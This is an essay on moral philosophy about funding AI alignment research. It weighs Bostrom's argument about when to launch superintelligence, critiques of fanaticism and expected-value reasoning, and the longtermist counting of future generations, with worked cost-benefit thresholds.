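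Slow agendas would look much better if other research extended people's lives first. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment expected within five years that would slow age-related decline by 90%. A 50-year wait would then lead to about as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years would without the treatment. He also warns that a long pause could become permanent, move development to less careful countries, or let computing power build up until progress resumes dangerously fast. A funder should count these risks against any agenda that needs a long pause.

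### Should anyone accept these risks?

Many objections to Bostrom's paper concern what his calculation leaves out. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, writes that the average person would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a 1,000-year life. He offers no survey, but Bostrom's assumptions about extra years do seem too bold. They imply that a person should accept a 40% risk of immediate death in return for doubling her remaining life. Bostrom thinks few people would accept a 50% risk for the same reward, even with a small bonus, and many would presumably refuse at 40% too.

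Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A surgeon needs the patient's consent even when an operation would raise the patient's life expectancy, and Häggström thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch. Bostrom replied that the actual process probably won't be as legitimate as it should be, so people still need to know which way to push it. His reply is a reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone the right to impose the risk without consent.

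Another complaint is that Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusion by saying he was only exploring one perspective. He does say in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. He has since added that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole of ethics, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view.

#### The premise does most of the work

If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60 years rather than 1,400, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never model would be 33%. If it added no years and didn't improve quality of life, that limit would be zero.

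Uncertainty about life extension matters less than one might expect if future years aren't discounted. With a 10% chance of living another 1,400 years and a 90% chance of the usual 40, people who survive the launch would live another 176 years on average, and launching would still be worth a risk of up to 77% in the model. At a 3% discount rate, the limit would be only 7%. Very high acceptable risks therefore require either near-certainty about life extension or the view that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as one now.

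Medical progress might also extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom shows how this would change the best launch date but doesn't estimate how likely it is. If people alive today had a good chance of living much longer this way, they would have more to lose from a risky launch and less to gain.

#### Children and the survival of humanity

An old woman might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that her grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for her sake, so concern for family roughly cancels out. This seems plausible for people who are already alive, but it doesn't answer Häggström, who also cares about future generations. Bostrom has rightly pointed out that governments give people in the distant future little weight, but people can care far less about future generations than about themselves and still strongly prefer that humanity doesn't end.

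A strict present-generation test leaves out people's concern for humanity's survival, but even a modest concern would make a large difference. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make that survival more likely. In Bostrom's basic case, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait about 20 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19%.

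#### Who gains and who dies

Life expectancy is an average, so Bostrom's basic model treats a 50% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of half the population. Critics have pointed out that killing 97% of people to give the other 3% another 1,400 years would therefore count as an improvement under the model. Bostrom has replied that the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a dangerous technology to proceed. His later models give less value to each additional year of life, but they still don't distinguish between a risk that everyone dies and the certain death of some.

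The average can also hide who receives the benefits. Bostrom argues that the poor have more to gain from an early launch, but his argument assumes that the new treatments reach them. If only one person in ten received the treatments and everyone else lived an ordinary lifespan, survivors would live another 176 years on average. Under the now-or-never model, launching would still be worthwhile at a 77% risk of killing everyone, even though nine in ten people would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

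## Does fanaticism become a worry only when future generations are counted?

Fanaticism is a worry mostly when future generations are counted. Only 8.2 billion people are alive to save, which limits how small a chance can be worth taking for their sake. If everyone who might ever live counts equally, the smallest chance worth taking becomes more than 100 trillion times smaller, and if the future might be infinite, there is no limit. But the limit could also weaken without counting future people if those alive today could live very long lives, and some people distrust small probabilities however large the benefit.

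### The limit for people alive today

Fanaticism is the view that for any sure good and any tiny probability, some prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure good. Suppose a funder counts only people alive today, counts them equally, and ranks her options by expected value. A gamble that might save all 8.2 billion of them beats saving one person for certain only if its chance of success is above 1 in 8.2 billion. If the chance is 1 in 10 billion, she should save the one person, and no bigger prize could change that, because the gamble's prize already includes everyone she counts.

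She needs better odds when she gives up more, so a $10 million project must cut the risk by 1 in 4.1 million to meet the charity threshold.

The same limit blocks the best-known arguments for fanaticism. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) opens with the dying person described earlier, to whom the devil offers 50,000 tempting trades. Suppose the devil instead offers the funder lives saved rather than years. She starts with one life saved for certain, and each trade multiplies the number of lives by ten and lowers the chance of saving them by 0.1%. After nine trades, she has a 99.1% chance of saving a billion people. A tenth trade gives her a 99.0% chance of saving everyone, and the trades end because there is no one else to save. If each trade raised the number of lives by only slightly more than 0.1%, her chance could fall to about 1 in 8.2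 billion, but no lower.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be "reckless", which is nearly the same as fanatical. It may be "timid", meaning that it sometimes refuses to trade a slightly lower chance of a prize for a larger prize, however much larger. Or it may allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. The funder doesn't have to choose among these as long as the prizes are present lives, because too few people are alive today for the prizes to grow large enough to force the choice.

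*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) uses a similar series of trades. The first gives up saving one life for certain in return for a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion, which is already more people than are alive today. The second requires a number of lives written as 1 followed by 10 billion zeros.

This protection comes from the size of the world's population, though, not from the funder's theory. Wilkinson points out that even narrow person-affecting views, which give no weight to bringing new people into existence, set no upper limit on how good an outcome could be. If the funder discovered that 10<sup>30</sup> people were already living on other planets and that her grant might save them, ranking by expected value would lead her to fund it even if its chance of success were absurdly small. She doesn't need to solve that problem to decide on a $10 million grant on Earth.

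### Adding future people

Greaves and MacAskill give three estimates of the expected number of future lives. The table applies the charity threshold to each, with the same $10 million project and values of R, S and U as before.

| Who counts | Lives at stake | Smallest cut in risk worth $10 million | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8.2 billion | 1 in 4.1 million | 1 in 410 |
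| Future people, restricted estimate | 10<sup>14</sup> | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 5 million |
| Future people, low estimate | 10<sup>18</sup> | 1 in 500 trillion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Future people, main estimate | 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 in 10<sup>21</sup> | 2 in 10<sup>17</sup> |

On the main estimate, the project is worth funding if it cuts the risk by at least 2 in 10<sup>21</sup>, which is only about ten times the chance that the dying person's last ticket works. At Greaves and MacAskill's own figure of $4,000 per life saved with bednets, the threshold is 2.5 in 10<sup>21</sup>.

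The 10<sup>24</sup> estimate also depends on small probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill explain that the largest future a person doesn't rule out tends to determine the estimate. Someone who gives humanity a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way should expect at least 10<sup>32</sup> future lives from that possibility alone. A funder who uses the main estimate therefore multiplies a small chance that her project matters by a small chance that the future is enormous.

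The figure of 10<sup>24</sup> is finite, but nothing in the method prevents a higher one. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if there is any chance of an infinite future, a reckless theory must rank even the tiniest chance of securing it above any finite good.

Numbers this large make the quality of the research almost irrelevant. Greaves and MacAskill consider a pessimistic case in which the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001% and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that chance. On the main estimate, the money still saves 100 trillion lives. On the restricted estimate it saves 10,000, far fewer than bednets would, and if only people alive today count, it saves less than one. Greaves and MacAskill think these assumptions are unreasonably pessimistic, and they may be right. But a funder who would reach the same conclusion even on these assumptions has little reason to find out whether the research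 works.

The forum post *is the far future irrelevant for moral decision making* summarises an argument by Lundgren and Kudlek (2024) that longtermists haven't shown that any of this affects real decisions. People could see that slavery was wrong without thinking about the far future, and they can see that existential risks are urgent by considering the present and the next few generations.

That is plausible for large risks, but the search for the last big asteroids is a counterexample. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that the chance of an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide hitting Earth in the next century is 1 in 150 million, and that finding all the remaining ones would cost up to $1.2 billion. They assume that a warning would let people reduce the danger of extinction by 5%. Even if such an impact would kill everyone, the search would save about three people on average with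 today's population, at about $400 million each. No agency would pay that much. On the main estimate of future lives, however, every $100 spent on the search saves about 300,000 lives on average, because it slightly reduces the chance of extinction.

A person can also reach these vast numbers without believing that it is good to create more people. Greaves and MacAskill describe futures in which a dictator, or an AI system with the wrong goals, controls an enormous population for as long as civilisation lasts. If those people will exist either way, someone who is indifferent to extinction can still care how well their lives go.

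### How longtermism overshoots

Shulman and Thornley object that a government that saw the loss of future generations as overwhelming would demand extreme sacrifices for tiny cuts in risk. Suppose an agency valued 10<sup>24</sup> future lives at $7 million each. It would be willing to give up a year of American output, about $31 trillion, to cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 200 quadrillion. If it counted only Americans alive today, on Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, it would give up that much only for a cut of at least 6 percentage points.

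They list some of the things a government might do if it took the longtermist premise seriously:

- pay scientists large salaries not to develop risky technologies;
- build self-sufficient colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents could never rejoin the rest of the world;
- raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts to pay for it all.

Cost-benefit analysis avoids fanaticism because it is based on what citizens would pay to reduce their own risk, and they can't pay more than they have.

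Overshooting differs slightly from fanaticism. A government that spent half its income to remove a 10% risk of extinction would be asking a lot of its citizens, but not for the sake of a tiny chance. Both problems arise because the number of possible future lives is so large that nothing else can outweigh it.

Shulman and Thornley think that a government loses little by ignoring the number of future people, because the best ways to reduce existential risk, including AI safety work, already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. A strong longtermist policy would mainly add measures that are less effective and partly overlap with those already in place. If they are right, a government rarely needs to consider future generations when making decisions about alignment research. They give reasons to expect these diminishing returns but don't measure them, and their main exception is refuges.

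Toby Ord, whose risk estimates they use, doesn't accept that longtermism has to demand too much. He argues that many moral views treat extinction as especially bad for reasons that don't depend on how many people would live in the future. Someone might see her generation as part of a partnership with the 10,000 before it and not want hers to end it. She would pay more to prevent extinction than a standard analysis allows, but not without limit. Ord adds that a person can value everyone equally, whenever they live, and still limit what a government may demand of its citizens. Most people who think that foreigners matter equally don't conclude that their own country must give away nearly everything it has. Ord's own proposals are also moderate. He suggests that the world might eventually spend 1% of its output on protecting its future.

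Thornley replied that he and Shulman were criticising only the argument based on the huge number of good lives that might follow. He agreed that other longtermist arguments don't overshoot. His concern is that a government can't use them to work out how much risk a measure must remove, per $1 billion, to be worth funding. He also corrected Ord's comparison of their budgets, since the $400 billion package covers ten years, not one, and so comes to about 0.13% of American output a year.

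Thornley's reply is a good reason for a finance ministry to prefer cost-benefit analysis. But it doesn't refute Ord's main point, because someone can give future generations a great deal of weight without being a fanatic, as long as she sets a limit that doesn't depend on how many of them there might be. A limit on what governments may impose won't help a philanthropist, who is spending her own money and has to decide for herself how small a chance is too small.

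### Distrust of small probabilities

A $10 million project that just passes the government threshold cuts the risk by 1 in 52 million and will almost certainly make no difference. Someone who thinks we should ignore any chance below one in a million will ignore this project whether it protects 8 billion people or 10<sup>24</sup>, so leaving future generations out of the calculation doesn't answer her objection.

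A fixed cutoff like hers is hard to defend, because she would turn down each of a hundred such projects even though their combined effect is above it. Intuition is also a poor guide to a chance as small as 1 in 52 million, because it seems to misjudge much larger ones. Wilkinson cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. In another experiment, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

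The reason a probability is small also matters. The 1 in 52 million is the product of four much larger probabilities, and a funder can look for evidence about each and change her mind. In Wilkinson's positronium example, the bet succeeds only if the whole universe has an unlikely structure, and no amount of money would improve those odds.

The philosopher Bradley Monton gives a better reason for distrust. Choosing the option with the highest expected value works well for someone who makes the same kind of bet many times, because her wins and losses average out. But people live only once and make too few bets to expect a win at very long odds. Wilkinson thinks this is a fair point about a person's own life but a weaker one about morality, because many people make moral gambles and some of those gambles will succeed.

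Wilkinson's reply works better for bednets than for alignment research. Every alignment project is a bet on preventing the same event, which will happen once or not at all, so a thousand funders could spend their money well and still prevent nothing. But if misaligned AI has, say, a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the field as a whole is not betting at tiny odds. Someone who would pay for the collective effort has some reason to contribute her share, even though it probably won't make the difference.

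Petra Kosonen argues that longtermism can survive even if people discount small probabilities, according to the *Summary* of her paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*. If she is right, people can reject fanaticism and still count future generations.

### Lives without a limit

In Beckstead and Thomas's story, the devil offers extra years of life to one person who is already alive. The paradox can therefore arise without counting future generations, if a single life can become long enough.

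In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that some people alive today may have most of their well-being in the far future. They start with treatments that stop ageing. If everyone kept the death rate of an American aged about 30, roughly 0.13% a year, people would live for another 770 years on average. Even with an 8% chance of receiving such a treatment, a person would have more expected years of life after the next century than during it.

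Even 770 years of life per person isn't nearly enough to remove the limit. If the average person now has 40 years left, 770 years is about 19 times as much, so the smallest chance of saving everyone that could be worth one ordinary life would fall from 1 in 8.2 billion to about 1 in 160 billion. To match 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, each person alive today would need about 120 trillion ordinary lifetimes.

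Gustafsson and Kosonen reach numbers on that scale through uploading, which means scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer. A simulated person could be copied, and the copies could make more copies. If the well-being of every copy counts as the original person's own, she could have an immense amount to gain. They claim only that a small chance of uploading working is enough for her far future to matter overwhelmingly more to her than the next hundred years. In a footnote, they acknowledge that this may look like fanaticism, but reply that anyone who departs from expected utility theory is open to a "money pump", a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave her worse off.

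This is an exception to the claim that fanaticism needs future generations, but it depends on contested philosophy. The simulation has to be conscious, the original person has to survive in it in the way that matters, and a thousand copies have to be better for her than one. Even an endless life may have limited value if future years matter to a simulated person only in proportion to how much of her psychology remains. If she keeps 99% of it from each year to the next, then by Gustafsson and Kosonen's formula, living forever is worth only as much as 99 years with her psychology intact. They accept that a single long simulation probably isn't enough, so they rely on copies.

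Extra years can also be worth less than earlier ones, as some of Bostrom's models assume. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the value of additional happy years has an upper limit, though they find a limit more plausible for years of life than for other goods.

A funder choosing between alignment research and bednets is further protected from fanaticism, because longer lives make both more valuable. The smallest chance of saving everyone alive that is worth taking over saving one life for certain then goes back to 1 in 8.2 billion. It can fall below that only when she compares research with something that doesn't save lives, such as a new concert hall.

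### A small doubt about who counts

Suppose the funder is 99% sure that only present people matter but gives a 1% chance to the view that all future people matter equally. If she treats this moral doubt like any other uncertainty and maximises expected value, the 1% chance dominates her decision. It is worth 10<sup>22</sup> expected lives on the main estimate, so her $10 million project breaks even if it cuts the risk by 2 in 10<sup>19</sup>. Beckstead and Thomas make the general point that, on this approach, anyone who gives recklessness any chance of being correct must act recklessly.

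The present-only test therefore protects her from fanaticism only if she adopts it as a rule about what to count. If she treats it as her best guess about morality, future people re-enter the calculation because that guess might be wrong. Beckstead and Thomas mention ways of handling moral uncertainty that avoid this, though none is free of problems. Governments often adopt rules about what to count. An American agency counts what its citizens would pay without first settling whether future generations matter, and a philanthropist could likewise set aside part of her budget for people alive today.

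### Worth funding, or best?

A team that wants $10 million and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success passes the government threshold but not the charity one. Under the usual assumptions, funding it would save 820 people alive today in expectation, while the same money spent on bednets would save 2,000. A philanthropist who wants to save as many people as possible and still funds the team must be counting something besides present lives, most likely future generations.

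She can make up the difference without counting 10<sup>24</sup> lives. The team does as much good as bednets if she thinks losing humanity's future would be as bad as about 12 billion deaths, roughly one and a half times the present population, on top of the deaths of everyone alive. She could easily hold this view for Ord's reasons, without adding up all the lives that might follow. She would still prefer saving one life for certain to any chance below about 1 in 20 billion of preventing extinction.

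This kind of concern is fairly common. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when respondents were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if each American would pay $5 a year because of this concern, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on things like refuges.

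As the team's chance of success falls, the future has to be worth more to justify funding it, and at some point a reasonable concern for the future becomes a willingness to pursue almost anything. If the chance were one in a million instead, the team would save less than one present person in expectation, and the philanthropist would have to value humanity's future at about 20 trillion lives to prefer funding the team to buying bednets. At one in a trillion, she would have to value it at 20 million trillion lives, which is more than either of Greaves and MacAskill's lower estimates.

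### The version that holds up

Fanaticism can be a worry even when future generations aren't counted, because endless lives for people alive today can also produce it. It comes from combining value that has no upper limit with a rule of always choosing the option with the highest expected value, so a moderate concern for future people doesn't produce it.

If people live ordinary lifespans, a funder can justify an alignment grant by the lives of people alive today without accepting fanaticism. She can check whether she is doing so by asking how low the chance of success would have to fall before she said no. Present lives are enough to explain her decision if she would stop at around 1 in 5,200 for a government, or 1 in 410 for a charity, but not if she would keep funding the team at one in a trillion.
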